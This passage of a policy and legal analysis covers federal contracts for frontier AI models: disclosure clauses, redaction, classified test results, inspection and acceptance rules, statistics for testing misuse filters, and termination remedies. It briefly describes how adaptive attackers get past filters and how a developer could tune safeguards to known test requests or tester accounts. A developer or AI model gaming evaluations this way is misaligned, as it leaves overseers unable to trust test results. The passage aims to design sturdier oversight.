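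The clause is unevenly drafted. It requires "advance" notice without setting a number of days, so a notice sent an hour before the change might comply. Most of the evaluation records are available only "upon request," which helps only an officer who knows what to ask for. The clause requires the methods and outcomes of certain tests but not the test version, the number of runs or the failures, so a developer could arguably comply with a two-page summary.

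The Defense Department followed with guidance dated October 20, 2026. The Vanguard USA, relying on DefenseScoop's reporting, describes three templates. The office that needs the model uses one to choose its transparency requirements, another lists the documents bidders must provide, and the third contains wording for the statement of work. MeriTalk adds that officials may tailor the language to the purchase's complexity and risk, and that contractors have 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output. Lyskawa reports a concern that officials could apply the broad language unevenly, which might deter smaller companies from bidding.

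The structure of Vought's memorandum would work well for safety documents, although its subject is different. An agency buying frontier access could keep the minimum and enhanced levels and require the framework, its change log and a system card at the minimum level. The enhanced level, for models near a dangerous threshold, would add test logs and safeguard evidence. The agency could also copy the three templates, as long as one person compares them before signing. If a document appears in the solicitation but not in the statement of work, the agency will receive it once, from bidders, and perhaps never again. The memorandum also asks agencies to label such requirements as material, which would work equally well for a safety report.

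Hickok (2026), who leads research at the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the documents will be weak evidence. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, she objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate their own models, although an earlier memorandum on buying AI required independent evaluation. She also points out that M-26-04 sets no minimum level of detail for model cards. Her example is Grok 4, which xAI released without a system card. The card xAI published later acknowledged deception and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what the company had done about them.

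Her criticism of self-assessment is hard to answer from the text, because even at the enhanced level an agency can request only bias evaluations "conducted by the vendor." Vought could reply that agencies remain free to run their own tests, and that vendors differ too much for a single standard of detail. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that many developers already publish at least some of this information, so the minimum level probably adds little work for them and gives the agency little information it could not have found online. The drafter of the invented contract can meet both of Hickok's points by specifying the documents' contents in the description and having the outside firm send its scores directly to the officer.

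### Secrets, hazards and classified results

Developers have sound reasons to withhold some of these details. Test questions lose their value once they leak into training data, and a log from a successful cyber test may contain a working attack on unpatched software. Vought advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The invented contract requires the logs but not the weights, and each of the four usual ways of protecting logs withholds some information from the officer, the agency's outside experts or the public.

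Redaction is the most familiar. The danger is that the developer blacks out the part that matters, so an invented rule for Exhibit B reads:

1. The contractor may redact only trade secrets, details that would help someone carry out an attack, and personal information.
2. The contractor shall not redact a version identifier, date, score, number of runs, failure, exclusion or reason for an exclusion.
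3. Each redaction shall carry a number, its category, its length and a one-line description of what is missing.
4. The contractor shall send the outside firm an unredacted copy on the same day. Within 5 business days, the firm shall tell the contracting officer whether each redaction fits its category and whether any hidden passage contradicts the visible text.

Under this rule, the officer can still check the trigger but has to trust the developer about the redacted text. Without paragraph 4, nobody outside the developer could tell whether a redacted passage undercut the conclusion.

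Some material is too dangerous to send, such as a transcript in which a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen. An agency specialist can instead read it on the developer's premises, using a locked-down computer and taking no copy away. The specialist can confirm that the transcript exists and supports the report, but afterward the agency can't reread it, show it to another expert or produce it in a dispute. The specialist should therefore write and sign notes before leaving, and the contract can require the developer to preserve the file, give the agency its digital fingerprint, and allow a return visit within 2 business days of a request. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the file since the visit, but not that the file was complete to begin with.

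With a confidential annex, the agency holds the evidence and only a short list of people may read it. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and agencies generally notify a company before releasing material it has marked as confidential. The officer loses no access, but journalists and outside researchers can't find out whether a version scored 14 or whether the officer did anything about it. The agency could publish each deliverable's due date and arrival date, which would at least show whether the reports were coming in. An annex also makes a civilian agency's file server a target for theft, so working attacks and biological details are better kept on the developer's premises.

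Data-rights markings control what the government may do with a document it has received. The standard civilian clause generally gives the government unlimited rights in data delivered without a restrictive notice, though the contractor has six months to ask to add one. A "limited rights" notice lets the agency use the data internally but bars disclosure outside the government, except for purposes the notice lists. If the list omits outside evaluators, the officer can read the cyber logs but can't show them to an independent expert. In a commercial purchase, the agency usually gets only the rights other customers get, so the drafter should state the permission in the contract: "The agency may disclose any deliverable to the outside firm, and to experts bound by a confidentiality agreement, to determine whether the contractor has complied."

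Defense documents also carry a distribution statement, one of seven standard marks showing who may receive copies. Under the defense manual, the mark alone doesn't authorize withholding an unclassified document from the public. A civilian drafter should likewise expect that stamping a document "confidential" won't settle whether it is exempt from disclosure.

Classified results are the hardest to fit into an ordinary civilian contract. Suppose the government tests a version on the classified cyber benchmark that Trump ordered in June and finds it dangerous. The contracting officer and the developer's risk owner may both lack security clearances. The agency could have a cleared official read the result and sign an unclassified statement giving the version, the date and whether the result calls for a restriction. If the contract lists that statement as a trigger for the restriction, the contracting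 officer can enforce it without seeing the score. But nobody without clearance could check whether the official had read the result correctly, and the developer would have little chance to contest it.

Secrecy can also keep either side from winning in court. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had ended a contract for a stealth aircraft because the contractors were late, and the contractors argued that the government had withheld stealth technology they needed. The courts could not examine that defense without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court therefore held that the government could not recover what it had paid and the contractors could not collect more. The drafter of the $12 million contract should therefore let a classified finding restrict access but tie anything involving payment to the unclassified 40-task test.

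## Setting acceptance criteria and inspecting against them

The evaluation report for the invented contract will probably arrive as a short summary with thousands of pages of logs behind it. The contracting officer must accept it, reject it, or accept it on the condition that the developer corrects it by a stated date. An officer who accepts the report before anyone has read the logs may lose the right to complain about what was in them. The agency should therefore decide what to check and what counts as a pass before it signs the contract.

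### Which inspection rules apply

Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation covers inspection and acceptance. In March 2026 the official code still contained the older text, *Part 46* (2026), but agencies mostly work from a shorter rewrite, Part 46 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which they adopted through deviations. Defense Department contracting officers have had to use the rewrite since February 1, 2026, under *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*. Among civilian agencies, the Department of Commerce (2025) issued a single memorandum on deviations for parts 1 through 53.

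The rewrite is not yet permanent. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) counts eight of twelve planned rulemakings as under way by September 18. Part 46 was in neither that round nor the June round that Government Executive (2026) listed. A drafter should check whether a later round has changed Part 46.

For this contract, the two versions differ mainly on records. If the contract requires evidence that the services conform, the older text makes the contractor responsible for keeping it. The rewrite drops that passage. The standard clause for fixed-price services still requires complete inspection records, but a commercial purchase normally uses a different clause. The drafter should therefore write the duty to keep records into the contract.

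Commercial status causes a larger problem, because both versions require the government to rely on the contractor for all the inspection and testing needed before the contractor presents a commercial service for acceptance. The rule covers only work done before that point, and both versions also require agencies to ensure that no contract prevents the government from inspecting. An agency can cite both points if a developer argues that the rule leaves the agency nothing to test.

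The codified section *12.402 Acceptance* (2026) gives the agency more support. It treats the standard commercial acceptance paragraph as suitable for simple purchases, but requires the contracting officer to add other inspection procedures in an addendum for complex services or services in critical applications. Part 46 describes complex items as having qualities "not wholly visible in the end item," which fits a frontier model well. The overhaul also reorganized Part 12, so the drafter should confirm that the agency's current text keeps the addendum rule.

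Part 12 of the *FAR Overhaul* also gives the developer a reason to withhold logs, because agencies generally may not require a contractor to hand over technical information about commercial software that the contractor doesn't customarily give the public. The word "generally" leaves some room for exceptions, and a developer can agree to provide more, but the agency should get that agreement before signing. The agency also needs permission to attack the safeguards, because developers' usage terms often forbid customers from trying to bypass them.

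### What a surveillance plan does

Under the overhauled Part 46, an agency should prepare a quality assurance surveillance plan together with the statement of work. The plan should list all the work that needs checking and how the government will check each item. The office responsible for the technical requirements writes the plan. In the invented contract, this is the agency's AI security office.

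Writing the two documents together helps expose bad drafting. If the AI security office can't say how it would check a sentence in the statement of work, the drafter should rewrite that sentence or accept that it is only an aim.

The acceptance criteria belong in the contract because they bind the developer. The agency can keep the rest of the plan to itself, including dates, samples and the checkers' names. It can then change the plan without a contract modification, and the developer won't know which week to be on its best behavior. An invented plan for the $12 million contract might include these checks:

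| Subject | Check | Checker | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation report | Confirm that all eight required items are present, then recount every total from the logs | Contract specialist, then a log analyst | Every report |
| Access log | Compare it with the agency's own record of failed connections | Agency network staff | Every restriction |
| Misuse filters | Send new harmful requests from ordinary staff accounts | Outside testing firm | Once a quarter, unannounced |
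| Incident notice | Trace the alert number to the developer's alert system | AI security office | Every notice |
| Risk register | Call one risk owner at night | Security desk | Once a quarter |

### Why acceptance is hard to undo

The clause *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (2026) makes an agency's acceptance final "except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud." It also allows the contract to add other exceptions.

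That clause covers goods. *52.246-4 Inspection of Services-Fixed-Price* (2026) has no sentence making acceptance conclusive. If services don't meet the contract's requirements, the government may require the contractor to perform them again, or reduce the price if repeating them won't fix the problem. Its definition of services includes material the contractor furnishes while performing them, which probably covers a report.

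The invented contract would normally use neither clause. Commercial purchases use clause 52.212-4. SamSearch's *FAR 52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2026) describes it as the core terms for such contracts. Under the 2002 text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212–4 Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Items*, the government keeps some rights after acceptance but must use them within a reasonable time after it discovered, "or should have" discovered, the defect.

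The strict rule may not apply to this contract, but the officer should act as though it does. In a dispute, the developer will produce the signed acceptance and ask why the agency didn't object at the time. The outcome will often depend on whether a reasonable inspection would have found the problem.

A run that appears in the log folder but not in the summary is not a hidden defect, because the agency could have found the omission by looking. If the developer's scoring program miscounts solved tasks and the agency never had the program, the defect probably is hidden. Deliberately deleting a run is fraud. A gross mistake amounting to fraud is an error so serious that no responsible contractor should have made it, and it does not require intent to deceive. Sending last year's scores under the new version's name might qualify.

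An agency that orders more evidence but doesn't read it may be worse off than one that never asked for it. Each log the developer delivers adds to what a reasonable inspection would have found, so fewer defects count as hidden.

A warranty can reduce this risk. *The Magic Keys*, an older law-journal article on defense contracts, lists warranty rights as a fourth way to reopen acceptance, alongside hidden defects, fraud and gross mistakes. Under Part 46, a warranty generally gives the government the right to have defects corrected for a stated period, even after it has accepted the work. That description would also allow a warranty on the accuracy of a test report, though agencies usually think of warranties as covering equipment.

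The officer can also accept a deliverable by accident. Part 46 warns that if the government does not promptly send a rejection with reasons, a court may find that it accepted the work by implication. This invented term deals with both problems:

1. Before presenting a deliverable, the contractor shall check it against the criteria in Exhibit C, and shall keep the records of that check for three years.
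2. Only the contracting officer may accept a deliverable, and only by signature. Silence, payment and use of the service are not acceptance.
3. Within 15 business days after delivery, the contracting officer shall accept the deliverable, reject it with reasons, or accept it on condition that the contractor corrects it by a stated date. If the decision is late, any contractor deadline that depends on it moves by the same number of days.
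4. For 12 months after acceptance, the contractor warrants that each report is complete and accurate. It shall correct any error within 10 business days after notice, at no charge, whether or not an inspection could have revealed the error.
5. The agency and the outside firm may test any safeguard from any agency account, without notice and despite any license term that forbids such testing.
6. Acceptance of a report is not agreement that the model is safe.

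### Three levels of criterion

Acceptance criteria for framework duties come in three levels. A completeness criterion asks whether the document exists and has everything in it. A consistency criterion asks whether it agrees with the contractor's own records, and a performance criterion asks whether the safeguard works when somebody tests it. These samples are invented:

| Level | Sample criteria | Skill the checker needs | What a pass does not show |
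|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | (a) The evaluation report arrives by its due date with all eight items filled in. (b) The risk register gives an owner, a deputy and a signed delegation for each of the four risks. | Careful reading. A contract specialist can do it in about an hour. | That anything in the document is true |
| Consistency | (a) Every total in the report equals the number of solved tasks in the logs, and the list of runs matches the test system's job record. (b) The decision record and the access log agree to within 5 minutes on when a block took effect. | Searching logs, reading timestamps and writing simple scripts | That the records are honest and complete, or that the test measured the right thing |
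| Performance | (a) The version blocks at least 495 of 500 harmful requests that the contractor has not seen. (b) The contractor raises an alert within 15 minutes of a misuse attempt staged at a time the agency chose. | Designing attacks, and telling a dangerous answer from a useless one | That the safeguard would stop an attack nobody tried, or that it will still work next month |

Each level can catch problems the others miss. Say the developer's report lists six complete runs of the cyber test with a top score of 11. The report has all eight items, so it passes on completeness. But the analyst finds a seventh run in the test system's record, which somebody stopped after 31 tasks, when the model had already solved 12. That run doesn't meet the trigger, which counts only complete runs, but the report was required to list it. The officer can reject the report and will want to know who stopped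 the run.

A dishonest contractor can pass a consistency check by carefully changing both the report and the records, since it writes both. The agency can make this harder by comparing the records with evidence the contractor doesn't control, such as the agency's own network logs or the scores that the outside firm sends directly to the agency.

Performance criteria come closest to measuring what the agency cares about, but they are expensive to test and can't cover every duty. For example, no test can establish whether a risk owner really has authority over an entire release. The drafter should pay for performance tests on the few safeguards whose failure would do the most harm, and rely on the cheaper checks for the rest.

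### When the officer needs a technical evaluator

A contracting officer can apply every completeness criterion without help. Part 46 classifies nonconformances as critical, major or minor, and requires the officer to get technical advice before accepting a deliverable with a critical or major one. A critical nonconformance is likely to create unsafe conditions or stop a vital agency mission. A major one is likely to cause what the agency bought to fail or to make it materially less useful.

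Before accepting a deliverable with a critical or major nonconformance, the officer needs the technical office to advise that the item is safe to use and will do its job, and to agree to the acceptance. If health factors are involved, the responsible health official must also agree. The officer can reject the deliverable without their agreement. This is a sensible arrangement for AI safety, because an officer under pressure from the program manager can't accept a version missing two of its nine safeguards without the technical office's agreement.

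The officer should also get a written technical finding in a few situations where the regulation may not demand one:

- someone has to judge whether a model's answer would really have helped an attacker
- the developer wants to exclude a run
- a new set of test requests replaces an old one and may be easier
- the parties disagree about whether a failure came from the safeguard or from the test equipment

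In each case, the evaluator should sign a short finding on whether the deliverable meets the criterion as written, and the officer should sign the acceptance or rejection. If an evaluator emails the developer to say that a report "looks good," the developer may later call that acceptance. The evaluator also shouldn't work for the office that depends on the model, for the same reason that a risk owner shouldn't score the tests.

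### How many trials a safeguard test needs

Part of the evaluator's job is to say how much a test result proves. Suppose the agency wants a stricter limit for requests for help building a biological weapon, with the filters failing on less than 1 percent of them. The outside firm sends 300 such requests, and the filters block them all.

If each request gets through independently with probability p, the chance that none of n requests gets through is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.99 percent. So if the true failure rate were 1 percent or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 requests would be less than 5 percent. After such a result, statisticians would say that the failure rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

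If a test produces no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of trials. With 300 trials, that limit is 1 percent. To show a failure rate below 0.1 percent, the firm would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires ten times as many trials, so an agency that asks for "99.99 percent effective" is asking for about 30,000.

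Under the zero-failure rule, the agency will often reject good systems. A filter that fails 0.5 percent of the time meets the agency's 1 percent limit, but it has about a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials and being rejected. The rule does keep out bad systems, since a filter that fails 2 percent of the time has only about a 0.2 percent chance of passing.

The agency can treat good systems more fairly by running more trials and allowing a few failures. Allowing 3 failures in 773 trials supports the same claim, a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence:

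| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 0 failures in 300 | Chance of passing with at most 3 failures in 773 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

The difference matters more when the agency repeats the test every quarter. A very good filter, with a failure rate of 0.1 percent, has only about a 30 percent chance of passing the zero-failure test four times in a row. With 773 trials and 3 failures allowed, its chance of passing all four is about 97 percent. A developer that understands this will refuse the zero-failure rule or charge a lot for it.

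A bad system can also pass if the developer may retest it until it does. A filter that fails 1 percent of the time has roughly a 40 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure at least once in ten attempts. The contract should allow one retest, after a documented repair and with new requests, and should require every attempt to be counted in the report.

By the same arithmetic, the invented contract's limits are weaker than they look. A version that just meets the requirement to block 495 of 500 harmful requests, with 5 failures, could have a true failure rate of about 2.1 percent at the same level of confidence, rather than the 1 percent the requirement suggests. Meeting the looser quarterly requirement of 475 shows only that the rate is below about 7 percent, rather than 5 percent. These thresholds may still be acceptable, but the agency should choose them knowing which failure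 rates they can rule out.

### Why attackers break the arithmetic

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and the requests resemble what people will send, and either condition can easily fail.

A testing firm might write 30 harmful requests and reword each one ten times to reach 300. If the filters treat all ten versions of a request alike, the firm has in effect run 30 trials, and finding no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 percent. The criterion should therefore specify the number of separately written requests and require the firm to choose them at random from a larger set.

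Adaptive attackers are a harder problem because they learn from each refusal and change their next attempt. Once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it and share it, and the filters may fail against it almost every time. The average failure rate over a fixed list of requests is therefore a poor guide to how the filters will hold up against a determined attacker. Measuring how long a skilled person needs to get past them is more useful.

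Making more attempts to get past a filter raises the chance that one succeeds, even if the attacker doesn't adapt. A contract that requires tests of filters should therefore also require tests of whether monitoring detects a person making 1,000 attempts.

An invented criterion for adaptive attacks could read: "Five testers from the outside firm shall each spend 40 hours trying to obtain the answers on a sealed list, and may share what they learn. None shall obtain a complete answer." This test is much more realistic than a fixed list, but it loses most of the statistical strength. If the testers worked separately, five failures would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a success rate above about 45 percent among testers of that kind. That figure doesn't strictly apply here because the testers may share what they learn. The agency would probably do best to use both tests, the fixed list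 to catch a filter that has become worse since last quarter and the adaptive test to find weaknesses the list doesn't cover.

### Checklists and graded rubrics

Most of the criteria so far are pass or fail, but a reviewer can also grade a document on a scale. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a rubric for grading developers' frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. It has seven criteria, including how credible a framework is, whether the developer can feasibly follow it, and how far it allows outside scrutiny. Twenty-one indicators clarify the criteria, and a reviewer grades the framework on each criterion from A, the gold standard, to F.

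Later assessments kept the grading but changed its form. Stelling and colleagues, for example, used percentages. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gives letter grades to whole companies. All of these assessments compare developers and inform the public, but their graders don't have to decide whether anyone gets paid.

A rubric captures differences in quality that a checklist misses. Two developers might both pass the item "the report explains how the contractor chose its thresholds," even if one gives a page of evidence and the other writes a single vague sentence. But when money depends on the grade, a developer that received a C will argue that it deserved a B, and the officer will have to defend a judgment about quality instead of pointing to a missing page.

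For acceptance, then, pass/fail criteria should be the default. Rubrics are more useful before award, when the agency is comparing offers and has more room for judgment. If a deliverable really does need a quality judgment, the drafter can describe each grade and state the minimum. An invented example for the full report after an incident:

- 0: the report gives no cause
- 1: it names a cause but offers no evidence
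- 2: it names a cause and cites logs that support it
- 3: it also explains which other causes the contractor ruled out, and how

The agency accepts the report at grade 2 or higher. Grade 3 earns nothing extra under the contract, but it could support a better performance rating when the developer bids again.

### A blind trial of the criteria

Before issuing the solicitation, the agency can test its criteria by having two people score the same document independently. Several companies publish reports on their models, so the agency can use one of these without needing anything from the developer. Both reviewers should come from the office that will do the actual inspections. Each should record a score for every criterion and the passage that decided it, and they should compare results only after both have finished.

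This differs from a Delphi study, one of the ways Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest for applying their rubric. In a Delphi study, experts score separately, see one another's answers and then revise. This helps them reach a considered verdict, but it can hide initial differences in how they read the criterion, so the drafter needs their initial scores.

Scoring one document will reveal the worst criteria. With ten documents and five pass/fail criteria, the agency gets 50 pairs of scores and can measure agreement properly. Suppose both reviewers give a pass in 40 cases and a fail in 2, and they split on the other 8, four each way. They agree 84 percent of the time, but each reviewer passed 88 percent of the items, and two people passing items at random at that rate would agree about 79 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning agreement no better than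 chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In this example it is only about 0.24.

The agency should then check which criteria produced the eight splits. If six of them concern "describes the misuse filters adequately," one reviewer probably wanted a list of filters and the other wanted evidence that they work. If two employees of the same agency read a criterion differently, the agency and the developer will too, and a court may well prefer the developer's reading because the agency wrote the criterion. The drafter could replace it with "lists each filter, the kinds of request it blocks and the date it was switched on," and repeat the test with two new reviewers.

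Low agreement can have causes other than bad wording. One reviewer may lack the skill the criterion needs, in which case the surveillance plan should assign the check to somebody else. Or the document may be so confusing that two careful people can't tell what it claims, which is a reason to ask for more in the data item description. The passages the reviewers wrote down will usually show which explanation is right.

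High agreement in the trial shows only that reviewers can apply a criterion consistently. They would also agree on whether a report has page numbers, so someone still has to ask whether the criterion is worth applying.

### When the developer works toward the checklist

The most serious objection to checkable criteria is that once the agency pays for a measured result, the developer has a reason to improve that result rather than the underlying safety.

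One way to do this is to tune the system to the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognized an official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A developer could easily do something similar by applying stricter filters to the accounts it knows the testers use. It could also tune the filters to the 500 requests on the contract's list without meaning to deceive anyone, because that is the list its engineers have.

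Drafters can cause trouble themselves by choosing what is easy to count. The invented contract, for example, requires 80 hours of outside testing, which a firm could fill with junior staff, and five years' experience for a risk owner, which is little evidence of judgment. Every such item takes attention that the developer and the agency could have given to something harder.

Text written only to satisfy a checklist is probably the most common problem, and language models have made it very easy to produce. A developer could fill in all eight items of a report without saying anything useful. Completeness criteria can't prevent this, and a tired reviewer may not notice it.

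One of the usual remedies is to test with requests the developer hasn't seen, so that it can't tune its filters to a known list. But the developer hosts the model, so each request passes through its servers and is no longer secret once sent. The contract can forbid the developer from using the agency's test requests to adjust its filters, but violations will be hard to prove.

A better approach is to mix old and new requests and compare the results. If the filters block 245 of 250 familiar requests but only 220 of 250 new ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the developer has tuned the filters to the old list or the new requests are harder. The evaluator can check which by testing both sets on a version of the filters that predates the old list. If that version handles both sets equally well, tuning is the more likely explanation.

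Unannounced re-runs address the Volkswagen problem. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars with portable equipment. The government can do the equivalent by sending test requests from ordinary staff accounts, during normal work, on a date the developer doesn't know. The standard services clause gives the government the right to inspect at all times, as far as practicable and without unduly delaying the work. Paragraph 5 of the invented acceptance term gives it the same freedom under this contract.

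Re-runs detect a safeguard that the developer switches on only for tests, but not one that works consistently against the wrong threat. A burst of 300 requests about biological weapons from an office that normally drafts letters will also look like a test. Spreading the requests over several weeks and many accounts would make the test less obvious.

A safety case is the developer's reasoned argument that a version is safe enough for the agency's use. It can cover what the checklist leaves out if a reviewer reads it alongside the checklist results. Of the three remedies, only this one can reveal a danger nobody thought of when drafting the contract.

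Safety arguments can turn into paperwork too. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's formal safety case was riddled with errors. Its writers had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left many hazards marked as open or unclassified. A reviewer with a simple completeness checklist would have caught those open entries, which is a good reason to use both methods.

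The agency can also make it harder for the developer to write the argument without much thought. The invented contract could require an argument of at most 20 pages for each new version. An evaluator who has not seen the checklist results would then write down the three strongest objections, and the developer would have 10 business days to answer them. Acceptance would depend on whether the developer answered every objection, even if the evaluator was not persuaded, because an officer can't enforce a word like "persuasive". An unconvincing answer would not be a breach, but the agency could still stop using the version, and the evaluator would know what to test next.

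## From a missed deliverable to a finding of breach and a remedy

An officer who rejects a report still needs an acceptable one. The remedies range from requesting a correction to ending the contract, and most failures should be resolved by the first few. Those early steps still matter if the officer ends the contract, because a judge reviewing the termination will look at what the officer wrote to the developer and when.

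### From a note in the file to termination

On the day a deliverable is late or fails a criterion, the contracting officer should record which term it breaks, what arrived and who checked it. The officer should immediately send the developer the same facts and state that the agency has not extended the deadline. In *DeVito*, the government could no longer enforce its original delivery date because it had let the supplier keep working for weeks after missing it.

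The officer then rejects the deliverable with reasons and asks for a correction by a stated date. Under the standard commercial clause, 52.212-4, the agency can require the contractor to redo nonconforming services at no extra charge, and can seek a price reduction if redoing them won't fix the defect. Correcting a report doesn't remedy its lateness, so a drafter who wants compensation for late delivery should put the amount in the contract.

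If the contractor doesn't make the correction, the officer can send a cure notice, a written warning that gives the contractor a fixed time to correct a failure before termination. Under the codified *Subpart 49.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, that time is at least 10 days. If too little of the delivery schedule remains for a realistic 10-day period, the Code of Federal Regulations (2005) provides for a show-cause notice, in which the officer warns that the government is considering termination and asks whether the failure had causes beyond the contractor's control. A show-cause notice also makes sense when the failure can no longer be corrected, such as when agency staff have already used an untested version.

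The officer can also withhold payment for the defective item, but the sum may be small. The invented contract prices all its cyber evaluation reports at $60,000 for the year. If the developer owes seven reports, withholding payment for one costs the developer about $8,600. The government normally pays interest when it pays late, but not on an amount the two sides genuinely dispute.

The GSA clause lets the agency suspend use at any time, so it doesn't have to complete these steps first. If a version is dangerous, the agency should suspend use on the first day and send the notices afterward. The right to stop using a service doesn't automatically include the right to stop paying for it, so the invented response term states when the fee ends.

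Suppose the invented contract also includes an option, which is the agency's right to buy a second year at a price fixed in advance. The agency can let the option expire without proving a breach. Officers commonly have to give preliminary notice about 60 days before the contract ends to keep the option open, so if the contract ends on December 31, the agency in effect has to decide by around November 1. ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) describes proposed changes to the option clauses, including one that would let the parties delay a deadline that falls during a lapse in government funding.

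An agency can't exercise an option and rewrite its terms at the same time. If the first year exposed a weak clause, the contracting officer has to negotiate a change before exercising the option, while the developer still wants the second year. Vought's memo M-26-04 likewise tells agencies to add its requirements to existing contracts, where practicable, before exercising any option to extend them.

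The last remedy is termination for default, which ends the contract because the contractor failed to perform. The contractor may then have to pay part of the cost of hiring a replacement.

### Different rules for a commercial service

The 10-day rule doesn't apply directly to the invented contract. Part 49 of the *FAR Overhaul* excludes commercial services bought under Part 12, and officers may use it only as guidance where it doesn't conflict with Part 12 or the contract's own clause. In a commercial purchase, termination for default is called "termination for cause." Codified section 12.403 requires a cure notice before a termination for any reason except late delivery, but sets no minimum cure period. Many officers would probably allow 10 days anyway, and a drafter can remove the uncertainty by stating the cure period in the contract.

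If a report is both late and incomplete, the exception for late delivery arguably means the officer needs no cure notice for the lateness, but the officer does need one for the missing contents. Sending one notice that covers both is safer.

Clause 52.212-4 also lets the government terminate the contract if the contractor fails to provide, on request, adequate assurances of future performance. After a late report in July, the officer could ask how the developer will deliver October's on time, and the agency could terminate if the developer ignores the question.

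These rules are still changing. GSA has told its staff to follow the rewritten Part 49 instead of the codified one, and left the existing clauses unchanged. In June the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) proposed a permanent Part 49 that would distinguish more clearly between cure notices and show-cause notices. A proposed Part 12 followed in September, and Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that it gave no date for a final rule. The officer should check where the agency's current text puts the requirements of section 12.403.

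### Who has to prove the default

A contractor can challenge a termination before a board of contract appeals within 90 days, or in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. In *Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987), the Federal Circuit held that the government has to prove the default. If the government does so, the contractor has to prove any excuse, such as that the cause was beyond its reasonable control and not its fault. A flood at the developer's data center might excuse nine days' delay, but a shortage of testing staff probably wouldn't.

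The government can lose a dispute over a termination even if it proves that the contractor missed a deadline. In *Darwin Construction v. United States* (1987), a builder had not finished on time, but the Navy had used the missed date as a pretext to get rid of the contractor. The Federal Circuit held that the termination was arbitrary. A contracting officer should therefore record why ending the contract serves the agency better than a correction or a deduction would.

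If the government loses, the termination becomes one "for convenience," which an agency can order without a breach. In a commercial purchase, the agency then pays for the share of the work done plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. Suppose the agency terminates the invented contract for cause at the end of August, with four months and $4 million left, and pays another developer $4.6 million for those months. The agency can claim the extra $600,000 from the first developer if the termination stands, but if it fails, the agency bears that cost and owes the termination charges too. SamSearch's *Termination of fixed price contracts for default* describes the same contractor liability for extra costs under Part 49, along with liability for other damages.

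A contracting officer with little documented evidence may therefore prefer to terminate for convenience from the start. The agency then gives up recovering the replacement cost from the developer, and the developer avoids a default on its record.

### Which duties are material

A termination is easier to defend if the broken requirement was material, meaning important enough to affect award or payment, because judges are reluctant to let the government end a large contract over a trivial failure. A fraud claim also requires materiality.

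In one sentence of M-26-04, Vought tells agencies to identify the relevant transparency requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract," so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct identified noncompliance. One bad answer from a model therefore wouldn't be enough for termination. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It covers truthfulness and neutrality, so an agency that wants to label a cyber test as material has to write its own contract language.

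The Department of Energy turned this instruction into a sequence of remedies. If the agency reasonably determines that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it may send a written notice with a cure period. The contractor must then submit and carry out a corrective plan at its own expense. If that fails, the agency may withhold payment on the affected deliverables, suspend particular AI functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, and terminate.

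Putting the cure period first would cause trouble in a safety dispute. Another paragraph of the clause makes the government's obligation to accept and pay for deliverables conditional on compliance, which suggests that the agency can refuse payment immediately. But a contractor would rely on the remedies paragraph, which allows withholding only after the cure period. The clause also allows suspension only after the cure period and doesn't say how long that period lasts. If a drafter copied the clause for a dangerous model, staff might keep using the model while the developer wrote a plan.

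MeriTalk reports that the Defense Department gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice. That is reasonable for investigating why a model gave a slanted answer, but far too long when a model has crossed a cyber threshold. The deadline also covers only the response, and the correction could take longer. The invented contract separates the correction from the response by requiring the developer to block the version within 48 hours, even if the parties are still in dispute.

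An agency could label every duty in the contract as material, but a label that covers everything says little about what the agency values. This invented term covers only four duties:

1. These duties are material to award and payment, because the agency would not use a version, or would pay less for it, without them: running the cyber test, reporting every run and score, keeping the nine safeguards active, and restricting a version after a trigger.
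2. On each invoice, the contractor shall state whether it performed each of these duties during the billing period, and shall list every exception.
3. Payment or continued use after a listed exception does not mean that the duty is immaterial.

### The False Claims Act after *Escobar*

The False Claims Act penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per claim at 2025 rates. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. Crowell & Moring lists this liability among the risks of breaking a material AI requirement, alongside termination and a ban on future federal contracts.

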